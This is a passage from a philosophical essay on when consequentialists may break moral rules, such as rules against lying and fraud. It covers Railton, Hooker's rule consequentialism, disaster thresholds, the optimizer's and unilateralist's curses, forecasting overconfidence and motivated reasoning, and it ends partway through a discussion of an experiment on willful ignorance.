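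Mason's reading seems more plausible for honesty than for friendship. Loyalty can require a person to take part in a friend's fraud, whereas an honest person can nearly always stay out of fraud by refusing. A rigid disposition to be honest still has bad results in some cases, such as when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, but such cases are far rarer than they are for loyalty. The complaint about motives also matters less for honesty. Linda wants Juan to care about *her*, but a lender can do business with a borrower who loves honesty only for its results, as long as the borrower will send true accounts even when doing so costs the borrower money.

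Railton allows for an even firmer commitment. He imagines a demon who punishes mankind whenever people fail to think like Kantians. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. So a person could, in principle, have good consequentialist reasons to acquire commitments that do not depend on their consequences. But someone who had done this would have no consequentialist reason to reconsider if the demon went away.

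### When high stakes reopen the question

People need some idea of when to reconsider a commitment if they are to avoid doing so constantly or never. Woodcock calls this knowing when to "pull the ripcord". They can't use the criterion of rightness to decide, because by that criterion any better option is a reason to pull it. He compares the problem to that of a soldier who is trained to obey without question but must still recognise an order she ought to refuse. Philip Pettit has proposed that people rely on "triggers", exceptional circumstances that interrupt their ordinary moral thinking.

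The comparison with the soldier is less reassuring than it seems. Soldiers most clearly ought to question orders to do something terrible, and a soldier who questions one by mistake has usually only caused a delay. Someone who reconsiders whether to be honest when the stakes are enormous is looking for permission to deceive, and mistakenly deciding to deceive could do a great deal of damage.

A single opportunity to do more good may not be enough to trigger Railton's condition. Juan already knows that the donation would do more good, and he doesn't conclude that his way of life is indefensible. But Railton says in footnote 29 that what matters is the balance of gains and losses, and that how often a person acts rightly is decisive only in the unusual case where every act has the same amount at stake. So one act with very high stakes could outweigh a lifetime of acts with low stakes.

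Suppose an official's firm honesty does 1 unit more good than a flexible character would on each of 1,000 ordinary occasions. On one further occasion, only a lie would prevent a loss of 100,000 units. If she tells the truth, her honesty will have left the world 99,000 units worse off than a flexible character would have, even though it did more good on 1,000 of the 1,001 occasions.

She can't know in advance whether that occasion will come. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, her honesty has an expected loss of 100 units, far less than the 1,000 units it gains. If the chance is above 1 in 100, the flexible character looks better. The best character therefore depends partly on a person's position, and a head of government might need a different character from a schoolteacher's. Railton likewise ties Juan's to "the ways Juan can affect the world".

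But mistakes also do more harm when the stakes are large. A flexible official will lie whenever she *believes* that the great loss is coming. If each mistaken lie does 30,000 units of harm, and she tells four of them for every real emergency, they do more harm than the justified lie does good. So even someone who expects to face decisions with enormous stakes can't conclude from footnote 29 alone that she should be flexible.

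Railton describes a different kind of protection for commitments in footnote 28. Staying home once wouldn't change Juan, but Railton notes that in rare cases a single exception might completely undermine a good disposition, and that the exception might then not be right after all. An executive who sends lenders one false balance sheet may need a second to match it, and soon lying to them is routine. If the first lie produces 50 units of good, but her honesty would have produced 80 over the rest of her career, the lie was wrong even as a single act. This protects ordinary honesty well but does little when the stakes are huge. One person's honesty can do only so much good, so a lie that really would save a city would be right even if the liar never told the truth again.

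On Railton's theory, high stakes can therefore give someone reason to reconsider a commitment, but only as part of choosing a whole character. Bankman-Fried, if he was sincere, could not have justified taking customers' money by showing that one transfer would do great good. He would have had to show that he would do more good over his life as a man who takes customers' money whenever the cause seems large enough, counting the times he was wrong about the cause or the money.

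## Could the rules themselves decide what is right?

On both Hare's and Railton's theories, people can act wrongly because they follow the best principles or have the best character, as the auditor does when she refuses to approve the hospital's false accounts. Rule consequentialists avoid this verdict by making the best rules the criterion of rightness as well as the decision procedure. If those rules forbid approving false accounts, the auditor is right to refuse, even though approving them would have done more good.

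The philosopher Brad Hooker developed the best-known modern version of the view that rules decide what is right in his book *Ideal Code, Real World*. According to Driver's (2002) review of the book, Hooker holds that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Hooker measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and subtracts the costs of getting people to internalise the code.

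### Why the best code is short

People have internalised a rule when it shapes what they want and how they are disposed to act, so memorising it is not enough. Hooker (2020) points out in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that internalising rules takes time and effort from both teachers and learners. The time and effort increase with the number of rules, their complexity, and how far they go against people's natural inclinations.

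The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, an entry that Hooker wrote, gives a small example. Once people have accepted a simple code A, it has a value of n. A more complicated and demanding code B has a value of n + 5. But A costs 1 unit to teach and B costs 7, so the totals are

code A: n − 1,
code B: n + 5 − 7 = n − 2,

and the simple code wins.

Hooker's calculation assumes that the rules are taught to children who do not yet have a moral code. If he counted how hard it would be to persuade adults to give up their existing rules, a society's racism would become a reason for keeping its racist rules. He wants the same code to be best for Mississippi in the 1960s as for Michigan.

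Hooker also assumes that some people will never accept the code. If everyone accepted and obeyed it, there would be no point in teaching rules about punishment, and the best code would leave them out. He suggests about 90% as a reasonable figure for the "overwhelming majority", but admits that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

Hooker works out what the code contains by imagining that everyone makes moral decisions by calculating expected value, and that everyone knows this. Because people's calculations tend to favour themselves, each of us would expect others to hit, rob or lie to us, or break their promises, whenever they had convinced themselves that it was for the best. We would spend a great deal on protecting ourselves, and few of us would do our part of a bargain first. A code that forbids assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking avoids most of this. The code also includes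 a rule about helping people in general, but this has to be weaker than the prohibitions, because otherwise the distrust would return. It requires parents to take special responsibility for their own children, since children do badly when nobody does.

These are much the same reasons that act consequentialists give for deciding by rules, but Hooker applies them to everyone at once. An act consequentialist should use whichever decision procedure does the most good when *he* uses it, so an unusually well-informed or powerful person might need an unusual one. On Hooker's theory, such a person must follow the same code as everyone else. Even if he could prove that he would do more good without the rule against lying, it would still be wrong for him to lie. The code could presumably contain special rules for surgeons or heads of government, but only if it would be best if nearly everyone accepted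 that people in those positions may follow them.

The difference shows up in ordinary cases. In one of Hooker's examples, an act consequentialist's boss asks whether he left work early yesterday. He did, nobody saw him, and the truth will only annoy her. If he has internalised a rule against lying, he will tell her the truth, and his theory may then imply that he acted wrongly. Hooker finds it very odd to condemn someone for choosing an act by the procedure he was supposed to use. On Hooker's own theory, telling the truth is right.

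### Does the code collapse into a single rule?

David Lyons argued in 1965 that rule consequentialism requires exactly the same acts as act consequentialism. Suppose stealing would do more good than not stealing in some situation. Then "don't steal, except in situations like this one" has better results than "don't steal". The same argument works for every other situation in which breaking the rule would be best. Once the rule contains all these exceptions, it never forbids the act with the best results.

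J. J. C. Smart, an act utilitarian, went further in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). He argued that no list of exceptions can cover every situation that might arise, so the only rule sure to match act utilitarianism is act utilitarianism itself. The best code would then contain one rule, "maximize probable benefit".

Lyons's argument works if the best code is the one that would have the best results when people follow it perfectly. Hooker instead ranks codes by the results of teaching and accepting them, which is close to what Hare called acceptance utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two reasons why a rule against stealing that has many exceptions does badly on this test. People tempted to steal will misapply the exceptions, as Hare's would-be adulterers did, and everyone else will feel less sure that their property is safe. A very long rule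 is also hard to learn.

The effort of learning rules can't be the main reason, though, because a rule can be short and still allow far too much. A child could memorise "don't steal unless stealing would do more good" in a minute, and Smart's single rule is even shorter. These rules fail because people would apply them badly and trust each other less, and because few people could bring themselves to make the sacrifices that Smart's rule requires.

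So the reply depends on what people are like. In a population of Hare's archangels, Smart's rule might well be the best code. Hooker seems to have seen this, since a 2005 version of his formula leaves out any generation that lives after some new development has made complex or demanding codes much easier to internalise.

### Why obey a rule when breaking it is better?

Rule consequentialists who avoid collapse face Smart's other objection, that obeying the code when it forbids the act with the best results is "rule worship". Smart asks why someone who cares about human happiness would obey it in such a case. He rejects the reply that obeying is best in most cases, because the question is about a case where it isn't. He also rejects the reply that everyone's obeying would be better than nobody's obeying, because some people can obey while others don't.

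Other critics have called the theory incoherent for the same reason. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, combines the two objections into a dilemma, arguing that the theory either collapses or is inconsistent. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* argues that almost nobody has stated the incoherence charge precisely enough.

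Hooker replies that the charge assumes an overriding commitment to maximising the good, which his theory doesn't contain. The theory makes two claims: that we should select rules by their results, and that the selected rules determine which acts are wrong. Someone who accepts both claims need not ultimately aim at the greatest good. He may want above all to act in ways he can defend impartially, and believe that following impartially justified rules is how to do so.

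Hooker also defends rule consequentialism without appealing to the importance of good results. He argues that it fits our considered moral beliefs better than its rivals do and explains them by a single impartial principle. Most of us believe that lying, stealing and breaking promises are usually wrong, even when they would do slightly more good. Rule consequentialism implies this and explains why. Susan Wolf makes the reply easier to accept by treating morality as a shared practice. She says a person can think that the practice exists to bring about the greatest good without thinking that this is the point of his own life.

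This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it gives the person Smart had in mind little reason to accept the theory. Someone who starts from the belief that only results matter, as Ellison said Bankman-Fried did, has no reason to accept Hooker's second claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that the reply is less convincing when the argument for the theory starts from a commitment to judging things by results. Hooker can tell such a person that his conclusions about theft conflict with what nearly everyone believes, but that person probably knows this already. Indirect reasons like Hare's and Railton's are more likely to persuade him, because they appeal to the results he cares about.

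### The rule about disasters

Smart's objection is most persuasive when obeying a rule would have terrible consequences. Hooker therefore argues that the best code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, and that this rule overrides the others. If someone has to break a fairly minor promise to prevent a death, he should break it. This doesn't turn the theory back into act consequentialism, because the rule applies only when a great deal is at stake, and a lie that would make things slightly better is still wrong.

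It is hard to say what counts as a disaster. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, discusses Leonard Kahn's case of a demon who will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. Obviously John should lie. Kahn then reduces the number of victims one at a time and supposes that at some point the torture becomes only a "near disaster". Richard Arneson had asked why, if it is irrational to follow a code when doing so leads to a disaster, it isn't also irrational when doing so leads to a near disaster.

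Part of the answer is that the threshold depends on the rule. Hooker thinks it takes a much smaller disaster to justify breaking a promise than to justify seriously injuring someone. Woollard thinks that sparing even one Londoner a year's torture is enough to justify an ordinary lie, so Kahn's countdown never reaches a number at which John should tell the truth. To restore the puzzle, Kahn would have to replace the lie with something like cutting off Harriet's finger.

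Kahn thinks rule consequentialism fixes an exact number of victims, the point at which letting everyone break the rule starts to have better results than not letting them. Woollard replies that a code people can learn is unlikely to contain such a number, because they would have to see a huge moral difference between torturing n people and torturing n − 1. She expects there to be hard cases in between, where breaking the rule is neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden. In such a case, we might not blame John for cutting off Harriet's finger, but we would expect him to regret it.

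She contrasts this with the 70 mph speed limit on the M3 motorway, which is useful because an exact limit makes dangerous driving easier to avoid and punishment fairer. An exact limit would be less useful for dealing with demons, since hardly anyone meets one. But the same reasoning suggests that a sharper line would be useful wherever many people are regularly tempted, as executives are to hide losses.

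### A fraud to prevent extinction

Suppose the founder of an exchange secretly spends his customers' money on research he thinks will make human extinction less likely. Extinction is a disaster by any standard, so the size of the disaster doesn't distinguish this case from John's. But John knows his lie will save the city and has no other way to save it. The founder's plan works only if the danger is real, the research helps, and nobody discovers the theft too soon. He could also try to raise the money honestly instead.

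Hooker says that the rule about disasters outweighs the rule against lying only where "the only way to prevent disaster is to lie", which would make the founder's fraud almost certainly wrong. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the rule applies when there is a very large difference in *expected* value, so a tiny chance of success could be enough, as it was for the sheriff when five million lives were at stake. Neither wording sets a minimum probability.

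The entry says that expected value has to rest on justified estimates of probability, not "crazy" ones, but this requirement applies to how philosophers compare codes. The founder has only his own estimate and won't know if it is crazy.

A rule consequentialist can settle the question by comparing versions of the disaster rule in the same way as any other rules. Woollard defines a disaster along these lines, as an outcome that the best code would permit people to break the rule in question to avoid. So suppose that the code permits fraud whenever someone believes that it would make extinction even slightly less likely, and that 100 people act on this permission. Two of them are right, and each lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The other 98 are wrong, and each raises it by one in 20 million, because the scandal drives away honest donors and discredits the research. The changes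 are

2 × 1/1,000,000 = 2 in a million lower,
98 × 1/20,000,000 = 4.9 in a million higher,

so the permission makes extinction more likely. With these numbers, it would make extinction less likely only if at least five of the 100 were right. Nobody knows the real figures, but a tiny chance of preventing extinction can't justify the permission without a comparison to the tiny chances of causing it.

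Another argument against the permission needs no estimates. Hooker thinks that a moral code has to be suitable as public knowledge. If everyone knew that founders of exchanges are allowed to take deposits whenever the cause is important enough, hardly anyone would deposit money with them, and there would be little to take. John's lie is different because Harriet can know that people will lie to her when eight million lives depend on it and still trust them almost as much as before.

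The best disaster rule is therefore probably narrow. It would cover dangers that are immediate and obvious to others, when there is no honest way to prevent them, and it would not let a founder decide in secret that his customers' money is needed. Under this rule, a founder who really was the only person able to see a danger to humanity, and who could prevent it only by theft, would act wrongly by doing so. Smart would call that rule worship. Hooker's best answer is probably that any code loose enough to permit this founder's theft would also permit theft by many others who were just as sure and were mistaken.

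High stakes can still change how much people must themselves give up. Hooker normally limits the sacrifices the code can require over a lifetime, because requiring people to keep giving until they are poor would be too hard to teach. Woollard notes that Hooker makes an exception when extreme self-sacrifice is the only way to save a significant proportion of humanity. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) goes further, arguing that the burden of teaching the disaster rule doesn't limit what the rule demands for preventing extinction. It adds that this demand is less alarming than it sounds, because removing persistent global harms also improves humanity's long-run chances of survival.

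None of this permits anyone to sacrifice other people. In another of Woollard's examples, John can save one Londoner from a year of torture only by lying to Harriet and undergoing three months of torture himself. The Londoner's torture is bad enough to permit the lie, but not bad enough to require John to be tortured. What counts as a disaster varies from one duty to another, so a founder might have to give away most of his own fortune to prevent extinction and still have no right to use his customers' deposits.

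### When other people don't follow the rules

Railton complains that rule consequentialism can count an act as right when a better one is available. His complaint is especially strong when other people ignore the ideal rules. Hooker's example is a rule that requires everyone to accept some burden to protect the environment. Everyone is better off if everyone complies, but if hardly anyone does, following the rule burdens you without protecting the environment. Lyons thought it unfair to require you to follow the rule in that case, and Douglas Portmore has argued more recently that you would have no sufficient reason to follow it.

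Hooker's theory contains part of an answer. He chooses the code for a world in which some people don't accept it, so it will include rules for dealing with them. And if being the only person to follow a rule would lead to disaster, the code's rule about preventing disaster overrides it. But these provisions don't cover a case in which nearly everyone ignores a rule and following it would be a pointless burden. Hooker assumes that about 90% of people have internalised the code, and a pointless burden need not be a disaster.

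Derek Parfit, who also came to defend a form of rule consequentialism, replied to Portmore that the best rules have to work well at different rates of acceptance. According to Hooker, Parfit thought that one of these rules would be not to make sacrifices that do no good. This deals with the environmental case, but it's less clear what to do when a sacrifice does only a little good.

Holly Smith pointed out in 2010 that the results of 90% of people accepting a code also depend on what the other 10% accept. If the minority's code is nearly the same, there will be few conflicts, but if it is very different, the majority will need more rules about enforcement. Partly to avoid such problems, Tim Mulgan and others have proposed choosing the code that it would be best to *teach* to everyone. They don't have to fix a percentage, because they count all the effects of the teaching, including those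 on people who learn the code badly or not at all. This makes the theory more realistic about moral education, but it still selects rules for a hypothetical world in which everyone has been taught them.

Parfit's rule usually still requires an executive to be honest when all her competitors falsify their accounts, because her honesty does some good without their help. If she sends her lenders true figures, they can use them to decide whether to lend to her, whatever the rest of the industry does. The hardest case is when lenders assume that every company exaggerates, and so conclude that hers is doing worse than its true figures show. Honesty could then ruin her company while leaving the lenders misinformed. But she can pay an outside auditor to confirm the figures, which would give the lenders a reason to believe her.

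## How much does the risk of error count against making an exception?

Hare, Railton and Hooker all appeal to the mistakes people make when deciding that a case is an exception. But keeping the rule might also be a mistake. Simple arithmetic helps show when the risk of error favours the rule.

### Why most apparent exceptions are false

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the classic form of the argument in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that if keeping a rule is best in a large majority of cases, it is probably best in any particular case, and that people know too little about the effects of their acts to overturn that probability. He concluded that although breaking the rule is best in some cases, "we can never know which those cases are", so people should never break it.

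Suppose that managers face 1,000 situations in which they are tempted to hide a loss from lenders, and that hiding it really would do more good in 10 of them. A careful manager recognises 90% of the real exceptions and wrongly sees an exception in only 5% of the other cases. Over all 1,000 cases she would see

10 × 0.90 = 9 real exceptions,
990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false ones.

She judges both ordinary cases and real exceptions well, yet only about 15% of the apparent exceptions (9 of 58.5) are real. Ordinary cases are so much more common that even her low error rate produces more false exceptions than real ones.

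She would also be right more often if she always kept the rule. That gives the right answer in 990 cases, and her own judgment gives it in about 950. This is roughly the comparison Moore had in mind, but it leaves out how much is at stake in each case. If each false exception does 1 unit of harm, the false ones do 49.5 units in total, and the 9 real ones outweigh that if they do more than 5.5 units of good each. Acting on appearances can therefore do more good than harm, but only if the average gain from a real exception is more than 5.5 times the average loss from a false one, which is a demanding condition.

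The economist Ronald Heiner used a similar comparison to explain why people who can't judge reliably do best with a limited set of actions. Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* calls this comparison the "reliability condition" and notes that a good set leaves out some actions that would help in rare circumstances.

Consequentialists sometimes claim more than this. *Naive vs prudent utilitarianism* holds that most people who believe they are the rare exception are mistaken, and that violating people's rights is practically guaranteed to have negative expected value. The manager's figures support the first claim. The second doesn't follow from the first, because an act that usually turns out badly can still have positive expected value if it does enough good when it turns out well.

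### When better knowledge justifies exceptions

The result depends heavily on the figures, as the following variations show.

| Real exceptions per 1,000 cases | Share of them recognised | Share of other cases mistaken for exceptions | Apparent exceptions that are real | Gain needed for each unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 17% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 48% | 1.1 |
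| 100 | 90% | 5% | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 2% | 55.5 |

Recognising every real exception barely helps the manager, but cutting her false alarms from 5% to 1% helps a great deal. People who claim their knowledge entitles them to make exceptions usually point to things they noticed that others missed. They would make a better case by showing that they rarely mistake ordinary cases for exceptions.

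Some exceptions are easy to justify. A driver who breaks a lunch appointment to help someone bleeding at the roadside is very unlikely to have misread the situation, and the help matters far more than the lunch.

A second opinion can also make a big difference. Suppose the manager hides a loss only when an equally careful colleague, judging independently, agrees that she should. They will both recognise about 8 of the real exceptions, and both be fooled in only about 2.5 of the other cases, so about 77% of the exceptions they agree on will be real. But most of this benefit disappears if the colleague relies on the manager's figures or wants the same answer. Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues were probably a poor check on his judgment.

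The unusual features of the manager's company give her a reason to exclude her case from the 1,000 only if similar features have separated real exceptions from false ones in the past. Her belief that the company is special isn't enough, because people who wrongly see an exception also think their case is special.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A manager in trouble usually considers several plans. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the plan with the highest estimated value creates a further error, even when every estimate is unbiased.

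In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will on average get 0.85 less than they expected. With 30 such options, the average shortfall would be about 2.

The effect shrinks when some options are better than others, though by less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and found an average disappointment of 0.54, not 0.22, when the three options are one unit apart. In that case, people pick the truly best option 73% of the time.

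The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes people too optimistic about whatever they choose but doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option that looks best is still the one to pick.

People usually know much less about the effects of breaking a rule with a secret scheme than about the effects of honesty. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a similar imbalance in a choice among 30 charitable programmes. Half had well-tested estimates, and the other half had estimates with errors four times as large. The uncertain programmes were no better on average, but in 93% of 10,000 runs one of them had a higher estimate than the best-looking tested programme. Usually, it was actually worse. A donor who ignored the uncertain programmes would have saved nearly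 twice as many lives as one who always picked the highest estimate.

An ingenious manager is especially likely to make this error, because the more schemes she thinks of, the more likely she is to wrongly judge one of them excellent.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior guess about how good options of that kind tend to be. As titotal sets it out,

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior guess,
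w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²).

Suppose that secret schemes to rescue companies do 50 units of harm on average, with a spread of 50 around that figure, and that the manager's estimates have a spread of errors of 100. Then w is 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.2. If she estimates that her scheme will do 100 units of good, its adjusted value is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−50) = −20,

so she should drop it. If the spread of her errors were only 25, w would be 0.8 and the adjusted value would be +70.

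In practice she would struggle to find the right figures, because nobody observes the true values directly. titotal also warns that a poor correction can add new errors. But taking the estimate at face value amounts to setting w at 1, as if the estimate contained no error.

### When any one person can act

In 1859 a grazier called Thomas Austin imported some rabbits to Australia, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits spread and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use his story in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a problem that arises whenever any one member of a group can act for everybody.

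Suppose ten people can each take a harmful step. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has a 10% chance of misjudging the step as good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Suppose any one of ten people can break a rule, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that an exception is justified. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is about 65%, even if none of them is selfish, biased or unusually careless. Since it takes only one person to act, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. The chance of at least one mistake is the same for one person who meets ten such temptations over a career and has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each.

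Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. One way is to share evidence and reasoning with the others who could act. But people don't always know who the others are, and the information is sometimes dangerous to share.

People can also correct their own estimates. A sensible auction bidder bids less than he thinks the item is worth, because if he wins, he probably overestimated it most. Someone thinking of acting alone can likewise ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

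If neither method works, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people go along with the group even if they still disagree. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the next year they broadly agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference.

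A founder who wants to spend his customers' deposits on preventing a catastrophe could ask why other founders with the same opportunity haven't done so. He may know something they don't, or he may just be the most optimistic of them. He can also consult the law, which already forbids the transfer. Or he could imagine putting the decision to a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that there are reasons to include everyone the decision affects, which here would include the customers.

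One objection to conformity is that it would also have stopped people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most others with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that more conformity would make things worse where people are already too deferential. That may have been true of science before the Enlightenment, but it seems less likely that financiers have been too reluctant to use other people's money.

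### How well people forecast

The manager's 5% rate of false alarms was an assumption, and research on forecasting suggests that it may be too low. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected over 63,000 judgments from 1,894 national security officials. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and the officials were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they were completely certain.

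The officials also tended to accept whatever claim they were considering. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. Someone who asks "is this an exception?" may therefore be a little too ready to say yes.

The officials answered these surveys quickly, and most questions were about present facts, although they did even worse on questions about the future. Friedman also describes a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were *under*confident. Trained people working carefully may do much better than the surveys suggest. Even two minutes' reading about overconfidence improved the officials' accuracy.

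DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, address more directly the question of what an act will bring about. They analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of social science projects, 66 of which had finished. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of interventions. Specialists in the relevant field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and confident forecasters were less accurate. Still, the average forecast predicted the actual effect fairly well, and some people forecast consistently well. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts, much as Smith and Winkler do.

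The evidence on expertise is mixed. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which social scientists forecast changes in society. Those who had published on a topic were more accurate about it, but the more confident forecasters were no more accurate than the rest. People who think they have unusual foresight should judge it by how their past forecasts turned out rather than by how certain they feel.

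None of these studies asked anyone to predict the results of a lie or a theft. People may well predict those results less accurately, because they can't ask critics to review a secret plan and rarely learn what would have happened otherwise.

Even moderate overconfidence can change a decision. The charity treasurer's secret investment was worth +4.5 if its chance of success was 95%. Friedman reports that when volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, gave an event a 95% chance, it happened closer to 85% of the time. At 85%, the investment is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5.

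### When keeping the rule is the mistake

A manager who never hides a loss misses all 10 real exceptions, and the people she could have helped may suffer badly. Caution can fail in groups too. If ten people must all agree to a good action, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as bad, at least one of them will block it about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be failures of this kind.

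Uncertainty about results therefore doesn't favour rules by itself. Chappell (2023) argues in *The Abusability Objection* that violating commonsense norms is hard to justify if those norms are very useful and calculations that favour breaking them are wrong more often than right. A defender of a rule has to show that both conditions hold.

The risk of error is a good reason to always follow a rule only if real exceptions are rare. Moore recommended unfailing obedience only to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. Suppose that breaking a law against sheltering refugees would do more good than obeying it in 900 cases out of 1,000. Someone with the manager's powers of judgment would correctly identify 810 of these exceptions and mistakenly see only 5 others, so she should trust her judgment over the law.

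False exceptions also have to do enough harm compared with the good that real ones do. This is plausible for fraud, because a founder who leaves his customers' deposits alone today can usually change his mind tomorrow, but he may not be able to recover money he has lost. It is less plausible when delay would be fatal, and someone who thinks civilisation is at stake will put the ratio of possible gain to possible harm far above the manager's.

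Moore also counts the harm of setting a precedent, which Mackie lists as well, since even a justified exception makes unjustified ones more likely, both by other people and by the person who made it. Suppose each real exception gains 6 units and each false one loses 1. Acting on all 58.5 apparent exceptions, of which 9 are real and 49.5 false, then produces a net gain of 54 − 49.5 = 4.5 units. If each act also does 0.1 units of harm by example, the total falls to −1.35.

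None of these figures accounts for bias in the manager's judgment. Moore observed that people who wonder whether to break a rule usually want something they would gain by breaking it. If wanting to save her company raised the manager's rate of false alarms from 5% to 20%, she would see 198 false exceptions alongside the 9 real ones. The average gain would then have to be more than 22 times the average loss for her exceptions to do more good than harm.

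## How easily do people talk themselves into exceptions?

When a manager misjudges whether to hide a loss from her lenders, her error can be random, and so as likely to make the lie look too bad as too good. Or it can be motivated, meaning biased towards the answer she already wants.

The difference matters because the usual remedies for poor estimates mostly reduce random errors. Suppose 25 people each estimate how much good the lie would do, with random errors that have a spread of 10 units. If they work independently, the error in their average has a spread of only 10 ÷ √25 = 2 units. But if all 25 work for the company, and wanting to keep their jobs adds 15 units to each estimate, the average is still about 15 units too high. Asking more colleagues would make the manager more confident without correcting this bias.

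Unselfish people can make motivated errors too. Someone who badly wants a charity to survive can be as eager to justify a lie that would save it as someone who wants to get rich is to justify a lie that would make them money.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, defends moral rules by arguing that people are prone to motivated error. His *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) starts with revolutionaries who sincerely think they are better than their corrupt rulers but become corrupt themselves after taking power. His explanation, as summarised in *Ethical injunction* on the AI Alignment Forum, is that corrupt behaviour gave our ancestors an advantage, but anyone who seemed corrupt had trouble getting power. The surest way to seem trustworthy was to believe honestly that one would not be corrupted, so evolution would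 have favoured people who believed this and were wrong.

If so, the thought "everyone would be better off if I took power" is poor evidence that it is true, because people tend to have it either way. Suppose a person would think it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. If it is true in 1 case in 100, then having the thought raises the probability only to

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5%.

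Yudkowsky calls this "running on corrupted hardware". He proposes a rule against cheating to gain power "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". He chose "would" over "seems to" because people who want power will insist that in their case the benefit is real. He considers the rule consequentialist because it is based on the bad results of letting humans reason case by case.

The argument depends on which way people tend to err. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who overestimate the harm that they do to others when they benefit themselves. They would need the opposite rule, or they would be afraid to breathe in case they used up someone else's oxygen. He also says he wouldn't impose his rule on a society of AI systems that made well-calibrated estimates. These systems play much the same part in his argument as the archangel does in Hare's.

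Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't support every rule. A man who obeys a law against sheltering refugees also reaches a conclusion that suits him, because obeying keeps him safe. If he distrusts his motives, he should distrust his reasons for obeying. The argument is strongest for rules against lying, stealing and seizing power, since people who break those rules usually gain by it.

In a second essay, *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky defines an ethical injunction as a rule not to do something even when it seems to be the right thing. Like Moore, he thinks real exceptions exist but people can't tell which they are, and he compares these exceptions to winning lottery tickets. He adds that some acts, including self-deception, usually seem to work but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered.

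Yudkowsky doubts that any injunction should be absolute. During the Second World War, the saboteur Knut Haukelid boarded a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. The watchman discovered his party, heard that they were escaping the Gestapo, and agreed to keep quiet. Haukelid thought about warning him but decided it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank and 18 people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but he "can't say a word against" what Haukelid did. Haukelid had no obvious personal gain in view, so there was less reason to suspect his judgment than that of a man who wanted to take power.

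Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation is hard to test, and the essays cite no experiments. But the argument works if people tend to favor convenient conclusions, whatever the reason, and economists and psychologists have tested whether they do.

### Choosing not to know

In 2007 Dana, Weber and Kuang published an experiment in which people chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. One option gave each of them $5. The other gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1. About three-quarters of the choosers gave up the extra dollar.

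In a second version, choosers still got $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but they didn't know how each option would affect the stranger. Taking the $6 was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5. Choosers could find out which for free by clicking a button, but about half didn't. When taking the $6 did leave the stranger with only $1, 63% of choosers took it.

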